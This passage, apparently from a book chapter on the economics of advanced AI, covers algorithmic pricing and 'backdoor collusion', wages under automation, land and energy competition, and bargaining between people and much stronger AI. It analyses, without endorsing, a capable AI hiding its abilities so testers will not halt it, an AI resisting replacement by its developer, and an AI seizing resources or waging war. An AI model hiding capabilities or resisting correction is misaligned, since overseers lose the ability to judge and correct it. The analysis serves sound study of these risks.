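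The leader prefers the higher price only if it gets more than half the customers, but the weaker seller must keep enough of them that it doesn't undercut. If the leader's share is s, the leader keeps to the higher price when s ≥ 1 − δ/2, and the weaker seller does when s ≤ δ. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at least 2/3, whereas equal sellers needed only 1/2. With a δ of 0.6, equally capable sellers could keep the price at 16, but these two could not, and buyers would pay 10. Two equally strong sellers would charge only 4 if they competed, so buyers could pay less than they would with unequal sellers, but they also run a greater risk of paying 16.

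Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that an advantage in speed can raise prices without any collusion. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and each sells 40 units, minus 3 for every euro of its own price, plus 2 for every euro of the other shop's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 10 euros and earn 300 euros. Now suppose one shop sets its price on Monday, and the other has software that responds at once. The slower shop knows that if it cut its price, the software would cut its price too, so the slower shop would win few customers. It also knows that if it raised its price, the software would raise its own by a smaller amount.

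The slow shop does best by charging 11.43, and the fast shop's best response is 10.48. Buyers pay more at both shops than when the two set prices at the same time. Both shops also earn more, with profits rising to 329 for the fast shop and 305 for the slow one, so the slow shop has little reason to speed up. Brown and MacKay found a similar pattern among online retailers of allergy medicines, where those with faster pricing technology charged less than slower rivals for the same products.

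Skill at reading a rival can also raise prices. In another run by Bichler and colleagues, the rival was a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the price-watching language model charged exactly the same price as the program. Each tie gave both a sale, so the program kept raising its price, and the language model's price rose with it. Both reached the top of the price range in period 21 and stayed there. A less capable opponent would probably have taken longer to notice that matching the program's price would make the program raise it.

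Share trading is the clearest real case of competition in speed. Dealers post prices at which they will buy or sell. Suppose a dealer offers a share at 100 euros, and news then raises its value to 101. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer, while fast traders try to buy the share first. If a fast trader succeeds, the dealer loses 1 euro. If this happens once for every 50 ordinary trades, the dealer has to charge ordinary investors an extra 2 cents per trade to cover the loss.

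In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured races between high-frequency traders using London Stock Exchange records of both failed attempts and successful trades. The races were frequent and typically lasted millionths of a second, and a handful of firms accounted for most of the wins and losses. Investors gain almost nothing from this speed, because the price would have adjusted a moment later anyway, but they get worse prices as a result of it. The firms keep spending on faster equipment because each would lose its place if it stopped.

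Whether inequality hurts buyers thus depends heavily on what the stronger seller is better at. Lower costs do not raise prices unless they drive the other seller out, but faster reactions and a better understanding of rivals can raise them even while every seller stays in business.

### How an advantage grows

A seller that wins all the customers also gets all the experience of serving them. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which a firm's AI agents generate data as they work, and the firm uses that data to improve all of them at once.

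Suppose two sellers start with costs of 10 and 9. The one with the lower cost serves every buyer at just under 10, and each month's experience reduces its cost by a tenth. After eight months its cost is below 4, while the other seller's is still 10. The cost gap has grown from 1 to more than 6, but buyers still pay just under 10. If the weaker seller had foreseen this, it might have sold below cost at the start to get the experience itself. Competing this way gives buyers part of the future profit in advance, through low prices, for as long as both sellers can afford the losses.

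In the past, growing firms eventually met obstacles, largely because workers can pass on only part of what they know and managers have to check that others are doing their jobs. Hadfield and Koh think these obstacles may limit firms of AI agents much less. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisation costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. That prediction assumes that agents do what the firm wants. If they are poorly aligned, the firm may have to spend heavily on supervising them, which would partly restore the old limit on its size.

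### When sellers depend on the same supplier

If all sellers rent the same AI model, buyers may gain little even when the sellers compete fiercely. Suppose the model cuts every seller's cost from 10 to 4 per unit, and its developer charges 5.90 for each unit they sell. The sellers accept because their total cost, 9.90, is still below 10. They undercut one another until the price reaches 9.90, so the developer gets 5.90 of the 6 saved on each unit, which competition would otherwise have passed on to buyers. The cost of using the sellers' next-best alternative, whether a rival model or the old way of working, sets the price buyers pay in this case.

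*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) analyses usage and access fees in a model of an economy that imports its AI. Usage fees raise sellers' costs, and access fees keep some firms out of the market, which leaves buyers with less variety. The real wages of workers displaced by AI may fall when cheap AI arrives, and again when its supplier raises the price. A monopoly supplier typically charges both fees, so if a government caps one, the supplier may collect more through the other.

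Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. This could happen without the developer intending it, because firms that choose agents by profit might prefer the ones that don't undercut each other. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, two price-watching sellers together kept 85% of the surplus, compared with 5% for two summary sellers. Riemer and colleagues expect competition between AI developers to worsen the problem, because developers would compete to supply the agents that reach high prices fastest.

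Other forces work against concentration. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. No supplier can charge more than the value of its model's advantage over the best free one. Developers that are behind can also catch up quickly. When each model ran its vending machine alone, Grok 4.3 finished with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537 and beat the newest Claude Opus.

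Good agents may also become cheap enough for small sellers. When each model worked alone, GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6 Astra, and it cost $104 to run for the simulated year, compared with $810 for Astra. After subtracting those costs, Astra's lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381. A shop with the cheaper model could therefore compete on almost equal terms with a shop that had the better one, though both would still depend on OpenAI for their models.

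## Whether less capable participants still have something to sell

Most people buy things with money they earn by working. If AI agents can do all of that work better, low prices may not help people much, because people may have nothing left to sell. A result David Ricardo published in 1817 is partly reassuring. He showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently.

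### How the weaker producer gains

Suppose an AI agent can write 100 reports or make 50 designs in an hour, while a person can write 4 reports or make 1 design. The agent is far better at both, but it gives up 2 reports for each design it makes, while the person gives up 4. Economists say that whoever gives up less to make something has a comparative advantage in it, so the agent has one in designs and the person has one in reports.

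If one design trades for 3 reports, the person can spend an hour writing 4 reports and exchange them for 1.33 designs, rather than making 1 design in that hour. The agent receives 4 reports for those designs, and could have written only 2.67 in the time it took to make them. Any rate between 2 and 4 reports per design benefits both sides.

Competition among AI agents helps the person further. If many agents make both goods, they undercut one another until a design trades for 2 reports, and the person gets 2 designs for an hour's work. Restrepo (2025) notes the general rule in *We Won't be Missed* that when one side is large enough to produce everything, its own costs set the prices. A small trader facing a large competitive market therefore gets nearly all the gain from trade.

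Ricardo's theorem guarantees only that trading is better than not trading. It doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on, or as much as they did before the stronger producer arrived. If the person used to earn 40 dollars an hour by selling reports at 10 dollars each, the theorem doesn't rule out a lower price now. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that the theorem also assumes the agent cannot simply take what the person owns.

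### What it costs to replace a worker

Now suppose anyone can add computing for another AI agent at 1 dollar an hour. A report then costs 1 cent to produce and a design 2 cents. The 4 reports a person makes in an hour are worth at most 4 cents, because no buyer will pay more than an agent would charge. The person still gains from trade, since spending that hour on a design would have earned only 2 cents. But an eight-hour day brings in at most 32 cents, so if food and shelter cost 40 dollars a day, the person can no longer live on what they earn from trade.

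Restrepo derives a general version of this result for an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing, and the supply of computing grows without limit. Wages approach

wage = A × C,

where A is the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. C is the computing needed to match the worker at whichever of their tasks takes the most computing to replace. In the example, A is 1 dollar per agent-hour and C is 4/100 of an agent-hour, which gives 4 cents.

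People may keep doing some work because growth does not depend on it and computing has better uses. Restrepo suggests hospitality and live performance as examples. Wages for this work are even lower than the formula gives, because otherwise someone would automate it. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing, so workers' share of income approaches zero.

Yet total wages in this model never fall below their level before AI. Suppose a small group of workers left to form a zone without AI, where they produced what they used to. If this raised total output, the wider economy must have been wasting their work, which a competitive economy does not do. So the group must have been earning at least as much outside the zone. (Some members may have lost while others gained.)

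A wage of 4 cents is therefore not necessarily low. If producing food took only labour and computing, an hour's wage would buy at least as much food as the person could produce in an hour. Trade fails to support people when the things they need also require other scarce inputs, and food and housing require land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then no longer holds, because the zone would have to compete with everyone else for those inputs.

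### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how wages might change on the way to full automation. In its model, producing anything requires many tasks of differing complexity, and machines can do every task below a rising threshold. As long as some tasks still need people, additional machines make human work more valuable, just as more ovens make a baker more valuable. But automation also pushes workers into the shrinking set of tasks that machines cannot do, which lowers wages. Whether wages rise overall depends on whether people build machines fast enough to keep up with automation.

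| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Each year, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Machines take over all tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines take over all tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

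With the values that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, a loss of nearly two thirds. In their formulas, 0.50 is also what workers would earn if there were no machines at all. Restrepo finds that workers as a group do not lose, but he compares the future with an economy that has no computing and produces everything by labour. Korinek and Suh start with an economy whose many machines already make labour valuable. Full automation could therefore take away most of today's wage without contradicting Restrepo's result.

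Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, even in the slow scenario where humans never run out of tasks. Minerals limit how many machines are worth building, so automation eventually outpaces investment. With the same assumptions about saving and depreciation, the wage ends at 0.14.

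Evidence from labour markets is mixed. A Brookings review of US research cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI, and Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but that this decline began in 2022. These studies measure the effects of AI that does some tasks, so they offer little evidence of what would happen if it could do nearly all of them.

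### Scarce computing and scarce land

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could remain well paid even if AI did everything better. In his example, a unit of computing produces $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient. He adds that more computing would not change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it.

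The example depends on computing that sells for about 2,000 dollars a unit. If suppliers can add units for 1 dollar each, they will keep adding them until the remaining engineering work is worth only about 1 dollar per unit. AI doctors will then charge about 1 dollar an appointment. If five human appointments do as much good as one AI appointment, a human doctor can charge only about 20 cents for each. The doctor still has a comparative advantage, as Noah Smith argues, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that covers rent.

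He expects computing to stay scarce partly because the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years. Korinek and Suh also think that computing could earn very high returns, perhaps for a long time, but they expect it eventually to earn no more than other capital. As its returns fell, the scarcity of computing would stop supporting human wages.

Noah Smith argues that human work is protected if computing power is the only limit on AI, but he makes an exception for energy, which people and AI both need. The owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Something similar happened to horses. Their feed became cheaper after cars arrived, but the city land and human time needed to keep them were worth more in other uses.

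Rising land rents can also make food more expensive, even when machine work gets cheaper. Suppose a day's food requires a plot that rents for 3 dollars a day and 1 dollar's worth of machine work, so the food costs 4 dollars. If a data centre operator offers 50 dollars a day for the plot, the food will cost 51. Even if the machine work becomes free, the food will still cost 50. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), cheaper production can itself cause such increases, because buyers can use the money they save on manufactured things to bid for land, locations and energy connections.

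Data centres and their power supply would have to expand enormously to compete for most of the world's farmland, and Restrepo notes that AI could help to increase the supply of usable land and energy. Still, Noah Smith now worries more about this danger than about job loss. In a preface to the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. Such a limit would help workers by keeping computing scarce and living costs down, but society would give up some of what the additional computing could produce.

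### Work that buyers want a person to do

The cost of computing cannot cap the wage for work that buyers insist on having a person do. Imas expects demand for such work to grow (*What will be scarce?*, 2026). About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, because people spent their growing incomes mostly on things other than food. Imas argues that if AI makes goods cheap, people will likewise spend more on teaching, care, hospitality and crafts, where the person is part of what they are paying for. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-made work.

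Imas accepts that workers' share of total income may fall, but not that it will approach zero. Restrepo would reply that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, since few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. That seems right for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less convincing for a friend's wedding singer or a priest. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

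Buyers do not always care who made a product. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, and the researchers also had an AI design games on its own. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. In a later study, the AI's games also outsold those of professional designers.

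Telling buyers who had designed a game made no clear difference to how much more they offered for the AI's games than for the human ones. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers also could not tell the two apart on their own, giving AI games a 59% chance of being human-designed and human games a 58% chance.

This test was unfavorable to human appeal because a game is easy to copy, buyers played for about a minute and never met the designer, and even the "human" games contained AI-written code. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a premium for human-made software than against Imas's prediction about nurses and teachers. Demand for human company also depends on who has the money, since an AI agent that spends its own wealth on its own aims doesn't need services such as hairdressing.

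### A model in which people should not buy from stronger agents

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that people do best by buying nothing from much more capable AI agents. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates, and each participant decides what share of its money to spend on each seller, including itself. Each wants the highest average benefit per round over an infinite number of rounds.

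Suppose two people get 1 unit of benefit for each dollar they spend on each other's work, and 1,000 units for each dollar they spend on the work of two AI agents. The agents also get more from their own work than from people's, so they never buy from people, and money that people spend on agents never comes back to them. Anyone who keeps buying from the agents eventually runs out of money, and their average benefit over an endless future is zero. So in every equilibrium, people trade only among themselves.

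This result depends heavily on ignoring any benefit that does not last forever. A person with 100 dollars could spend it all on the agents at once and get 100,000 units. Trading with the other person would yield about 100 units per round, so matching that would take about 1,000 rounds. Someone who gave each round 95% of the weight of the previous one would value the endless trade among people at about 2,000 units, so they would buy from the agents instead.

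Cai and colleagues also fix the benefit that each buyer gets per dollar, so a seller cannot win customers by cutting its price. In the example of reports and designs, the agent buys the person's reports because they are cheap. If money kept flowing from people to AI agents, people's prices would fall until the agents found something worth buying, much as Hume described for trade between nations. If prices can adjust, people as a group have no reason to withdraw from trade. But agents may not start buying until the price falls to 1 cent a report, so people could get some money back and still not earn a decent income.

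People in the model also earn income only from sales. If they owned shares in the AI agents' businesses, some of the money they spent would come back to them as dividends.

### Living on what one owns

Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so a collapse in wages only means that the household earns more from capital than from work. Real households own very different amounts of capital. The table uses values from the model's simulations to show yearly income before and after full automation, assuming each household's capital stays the same. Automation raises the yearly return on that capital, after depreciation, from about 6% to 40%.

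| Household's capital | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| Half the average | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Average | 1.68 | 2.34 |
| Ten times the average | 4.14 | 18.90 |

A household needs a little under 60% of the average capital to break even. In most countries the typical household owns much less than that, because a small minority owns so much of the capital. Average income could therefore rise steeply while most households became worse off. The 40% return comes from the model's assumptions, and with a lower return a household would need more capital to break even.

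Even a household with average capital could be outbid for land, as people were in the example of the hundred plots. Its income rises by about 40%, but the income of the household with ten times as much capital more than quadruples.

The assets a household owns also matter. If competition makes computing cheap, its owners may earn ordinary returns while landowners collect much of the gain. Rent could then rise faster than dividends for renters who own shares in AI companies.

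The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), he thinks people could live on what they own, like retirees, as long as everyone accepts the same law. That would require most people to acquire enough capital while their work still pays, or to receive a share of it through taxes or public ownership.

### What people gain from being needed

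Income from ownership can replace people's wages, but not their role in production. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies have served people partly because people had this role. Labour has received around 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms had to pay people to work, and could earn the money back only by selling things people wanted. Governments also needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate them.

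Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people might stay comfortable while a growing part of the economy served the needs of AI systems, such as more computing power. In the more severe one, people might no longer be able to afford land, energy and eventually food, even as total output grew. Either could happen without a sudden seizure of power, as firms replaced people with AI to keep up with their competitors.

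The argument gives too little weight to ownership. As long as people own the AI firms and decide how to spend the profits, the economy will keep serving the owners, though not people without capital. But Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might come to hold wealth themselves, or make the spending decisions in place of owners who can no longer follow what the systems do.

An economy can support people whose work it no longer needs, as it does with retirees. But the workers who pay for public pensions expect to receive them too, and retirees can vote in countries whose governments still depend on working people. If a government got nearly all its revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

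Work also gives people leverage because they can stop doing it. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after full automation nobody would miss their work. People who live on dividends have no comparable leverage, because if they sell their shares, the machines keep running under new owners.

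## Trading with a party that could take instead

Dividends, wages and rents benefit people only if whoever runs the machines keeps paying them. People usually buy things instead of seizing them because a fight, the likely punishment and the loss of later trade would leave them worse off than paying. A party much stronger than the rest might do better by taking. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, observe that the standard approach in economics treats economic activity as voluntary and typically ignores the use of power.

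### An economy without property

The chapter follows *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007), which describes an economy where nobody owns anything at the start. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take whatever a weaker one has without using up any resources. Each person can consume only a limited amount. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or that someone weaker holds.

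Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem can each use only one of three houses, one by a lake, one in town and one on a hill. Ann is the strongest, so she takes the lake house. Ben wants it too, but he can't take it from her, so he takes the house in town. Cem, the weakest, gets the house on the hill. This outcome is Pareto efficient, because nobody can give Ben or Cem a better house without moving someone stronger to a worse one.

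The general proof works the same way. The strongest person already has their favourite bundle of everything available, so any change to it would hurt them. The next strongest has their favourite of what remains, so if the first bundle stays fixed, any change to the second would hurt them. The same reasoning applies to each person down to the weakest, so every possible change hurts someone.

In the jungle, strength determines who gets what, as wealth does in a market. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, and some merchants have gold and want only houses. In a market, the richest merchant gets their favorite house, and the next richest gets their favorite of the rest. If the merchants rank in the same order by strength as by wealth, each gets the same house in the jungle. One difference is that a government can redistribute wealth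 before trade begins, as the second welfare theorem requires, but cannot easily redistribute strength.

Efficiency therefore rules out waste, but an efficient outcome can still result from robbery. In his closing comments, Rubinstein imagines teaching the model at a "University of the Jungle", where the lecturer could praise coercion with the same theorems that other universities use to praise markets. Without recommending the jungle, he argues that our opinion of either system should depend on what people bring to it and whether we approve of how they got it.

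The weak get something only because the strong can consume a limited amount. In the example of the hundred plots of land, if one AI agent can take whatever it likes and has a use for 60 plots, people keep 40. If it has a use for 1,000, people keep none, and this is also efficient if the agent's satisfaction counts. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that without limits on consumption the strongest would get everything. They defend the limits for human beings because human needs are finite and people who want endless wealth mostly want it for status or influence. That defence doesn't cover an AI agent that wants as much computing power as it can get.

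If the economy has to produce its goods, the outcome may not even be efficient. Suppose the strongest agent can power its computers equally well from solar panels in a desert or on farmland, and doesn't mind which. If it chooses the farmland, people lose their food and the agent gains nothing over using the desert. The slightest concern for people would prevent this particular loss, because the agent could choose the desert without giving anything up.

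### The deal that people would accept under threat

Even a stronger party usually loses something by fighting, so it has a reason to bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies a model that political scientists use to explain why most conflicts end without war.

Suppose people hold resources worth 100. If an AI went to war for them, it would have a 0.9 probability of winning them all, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. The AI then expects 85 from war and people expect 5. Both sides do better with any deal that leaves people with between 5 and 15, so they have good reason to agree to one. People would then avoid a war but still lose at least 85 of their original 100.

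In this example, people can expect 5 if talks fail, which is their disagreement point. They would have had 100 if the AI had never existed, which is their no-interaction baseline. Bargaining protects only the 5 for them. The slaves in Gauthier's example faced the same gap, between slavery and farming their own land. The gap closes when the two sides are roughly equal. If the AI had only a 5% chance of winning a war, it would expect to gain nothing from one, and people could keep the whole 100.

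War can still break out by mistake. If people believe the AI's chance of winning is 0.5, they expect 45 from fighting and will refuse to accept less, while the AI insists on 85. Goldstein thinks such misjudgements are especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He also limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. A much stronger party would lose almost nothing by fighting.

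### How much being needed is worth

Mohseni asks when a peaceful bargain leaves people better off than they were before AI. In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, and the outcome depends on a few quantities:

- The human share, x, is the part of the resources that people get.
- Capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources.
- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if it stops supporting human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At 0 it can do nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
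- Care, α, is the weight the AI gives to people's welfare. The rest of its weight, 1 − α, goes to its own goal.
- Each side also has a cost of conflict, which is what it loses if bargaining fails.

People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Each additional bit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, people need a share of only 0.2 for the same payoff, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

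An AI that doesn't care about people will give them that share only if their help is worth more than it costs. Alone, with all the resources, the AI produces κθ. With people's help it produces κ(1 − x). So it gains from the arrangement only if x is below 1 − θ, and for a share of 0.2 this means that its independence must be below 0.8. The table assumes a capability of 100. It also assumes that a share of 0.05 is enough to keep people working. (If this took more than 0.2, the limit on independence would be lower than 0.8.)

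| Independence | AI's output alone | AI's output if people get 0.2 | Largest share the AI would give | People's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Greater capability doesn't change these limits. An AI ten times as capable would produce ten times as much with or without people, so it would make the same choice.

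Competition among AI agents can raise the human share to the largest amount in the table, but no further. If several AIs bid for people's help and only the winner can use it, they raise their offers until the winner does no better than the losers, and people receive everything their help is worth. At an independence of 0.9, however, their help is worth only a tenth of the resources and people need a fifth, so more bidders won't get them enough. If the bidders are copies of one model and bargain as one party, adding more may not even raise the offers.

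People can also do badly while the AI needs them. Suppose a failed bargain would leave people with half of what they had before AI. They would accept any payoff above 0.32, which they would get from a share of less than 0.08. An AI that could dictate terms would offer no more than that, even if it could produce nothing on its own. Mohseni ran the model with more than 16,000 combinations of values. In 62% of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than if they had never met, but an AI that didn't care about people agreed to such a deal in only 37%. The percentages depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities, but the gap between them is due to the AI's bargaining power.

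Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells they live in, are the best-known case. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner survives in such cases because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform the function it had needed them for. Livestock survive, but people control how they live and breed.

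People can still have leverage over an AI that doesn't need them if they can do damage. If the AI also doesn't care about them, it will leave them a fifth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. If they could destroy 5 units, the threat would work against an AI with a capability of 10, which would lose half its output, but not against one with a capability of 100, which would lose a twentieth. Even when the threat works, the AI would be better off if people didn't exist, so the arrangement is closer to deterrence than to trade.

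### How much care would have to replace it

Suppose people can neither help the AI nor hurt it. Giving them a share of 0.2 costs the AI 0.2κ of its own output and brings people a payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to giving them nothing only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.2κ,

so its care must be greater than 0.2κ/(0.2κ + 0.63). That comes to 0.76 at a capability of 10 and 0.97 at a capability of 100.

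These figures are minimums, because an AI that prefers giving people a share of 0.2 to giving them nothing might still prefer a share in between. If an AI with a capability of 10 and care of 0.8 could choose any share, it would give people just under 0.14. Their payoff would then be 0.5, a fifth less than before AI. To leave people no worse off than before, an AI that could choose any share would need care of about 0.84 at a capability of 10 and about 0.98 at a capability of 100.

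The AI also has to care about people's actual welfare. Suppose it measures that welfare by a score that changes only half as much as the welfare itself. According to Mohseni's formula, care of 0.9 for the score has the same effect as care of 0.82 for people themselves, which is no longer enough.

The minimum depends on the units used to measure people's payoff, and there is no natural unit for comparing people's welfare with an AI's progress towards its goal. A minimum of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean "97% aligned". If we measured people's payoff from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the minimum at a capability of 10 would fall from 0.76 to 0.03, though the AI would behave exactly as before. On any scale, the minimum approaches 1 as capability grows. On the hundred-point scale, it is 0.24 at a capability of 100 and 0.997 at a capability of 100,000.

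But it does so only if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that each unit of resources becomes more valuable to it as it becomes more capable. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might have such goals, but one that stops at a million digits doesn't. When Mohseni let the value of resources to the AI grow with capability, 42% of the combinations required care of between 0.9 and 0.9999, compared with none when it did not grow. When the AI was very independent and strong in bargaining and people had much to lose from conflict, the median requirement was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them. So a good deal depends on what kind of goals AI agents turn out to have, which we can't learn from the model.

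Growth might also reduce the share of resources that people need. If the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100 while resources in human hands become 50 times as productive as before AI, instead of 5 times, people need a share of only 0.02. The AI gives up 2 units by letting them have it, just as before, and the minimum stays at 0.76. This can't continue forever if people's needs have a physical floor. However good the technology, a person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and land to grow the food on. But the floor may be low enough that a modest amount of care would be enough to meet it for a long time.

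### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

Early on, people can stop an AI's development while it still needs them. Suppose their payoff is now 0.7. If they let the AI become stronger, they could get 0.8 and the AI could also be far better off. But once it is stronger, it won't need to offer them more than 0.3. People who foresee this will stop the development, and both sides will miss out on those gains. The AI can't prevent this by promising them 0.8 unless something will hold it to the promise later. States have the same problem when a rival is about to overtake them, which is one reason they sometimes attack early.

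A moderate amount of care can make this worse. In an example Mohseni computed, people stopped development to both sides' disadvantage in 65% of the possible later situations when the AI's care was 0 and in 86% when it was 0.8. The AI's care had improved the deal people already had, so they had more to lose by continuing. The figure was still 43% at 0.99 and reached zero just above 0.995.

People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to appear weak, even if it cares about people, because it too aims to keep running. Mohseni shows that if an AI loses little by hiding its abilities and testers rarely detect it, every highly capable AI will hide them. A poor test result then no longer indicates a weak AI, and catching an AI hiding its abilities doesn't show that it is hostile.

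### Who can still refuse

So far "people" have been a single party, but an AI that depends on people may not depend on any one of them. Suppose it needs a repair that is worth 1,000 to it, and ten towns can each do the work and would accept a little over 50. They undercut one another until the price is about 50. If the towns bargained together, or if only one of them knew how to do the repair, the price could be anything up to 1,000. Mohseni proves that, in general, when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs it.

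Mohseni also computed an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI's care to be 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would suffer more in a conflict, which seems reasonable for people whom the AI can easily replace with one another. With the small group's advantages, the majority would also need no care at 0.5.

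At the end of 2026, AI still depends on people for most of its physical work. People mine and refine the materials, build and maintain the chip factories, power stations and data centres, and repair the machines. They also own the hardware and can switch it off. A data centre might run for a while with nobody at work, but not for years. AI depends on people much less for software and research. Robots able to run the whole supply chain for computing would remove most of the remaining need. Mohseni doesn't estimate today's θ, which would be hard to do because it depends on how long people stay away.

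Few of these people could refuse effectively on their own. The Dutch company ASML has considerable leverage because it is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Electricians are just as necessary as a group, but a data centre can replace any one of them. For now, they are mostly bargaining with other humans, since nearly all AI agents act for a principal. If AI remains a tool, α in the model is how much its controllers care about everyone else.

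### A law for both sides

Several authors think that people could be safe among much stronger AIs without being needed or loved. In a 2009 post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson hopes that people could live like retirees on what they own. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals respect property. For this to work, Hanson says, robots must keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people. A robot that broke the law against a human would then weaken its own protection from other robots.

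Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people should offer AIs legal rights before a conflict begins. Under present law, an AI system is property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, which gives the first AI strong reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace.

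Some obvious remedies fail. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it if it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off isn't credible, because people might withdraw it as AI becomes more powerful. The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract to leave each other alone, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations already can. People could then trade computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer, in deals small enough for a court to enforce. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and violence would end the trading, so both would lose the gains from later deals.

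The argument depends on how much repeated trade is worth to the AI. Suppose an AI could either seize 100 from people once or gain 10 a year by trading with them. If it values each year's gain at 95% of the previous year's, trading is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, so it will keep trading. If it comes to need people less and trade brings in only 2 a year, the total falls to 40 and it gains more by seizing. Mohseni makes this objection in general terms, and notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage will give people something to offer for longer than many expect. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that an AI will gain more from trading than from seizing.

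Rights could therefore keep the peace while AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still have a use for people. That period might be valuable, but it might also be when AIs acquire property that later lets them do without people.

### Whether the law would go on covering people

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports legal rights for AIs and gives reasons people might still be safe afterwards. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would do better by earning money and buying paperclips than by stealing and risking deactivation. As AIs became stronger, harming people would become easier but also matter less to them. Similarly, modern states could easily destroy the remaining hunter-gatherer groups but have little reason to, because these groups don't stand in their way.

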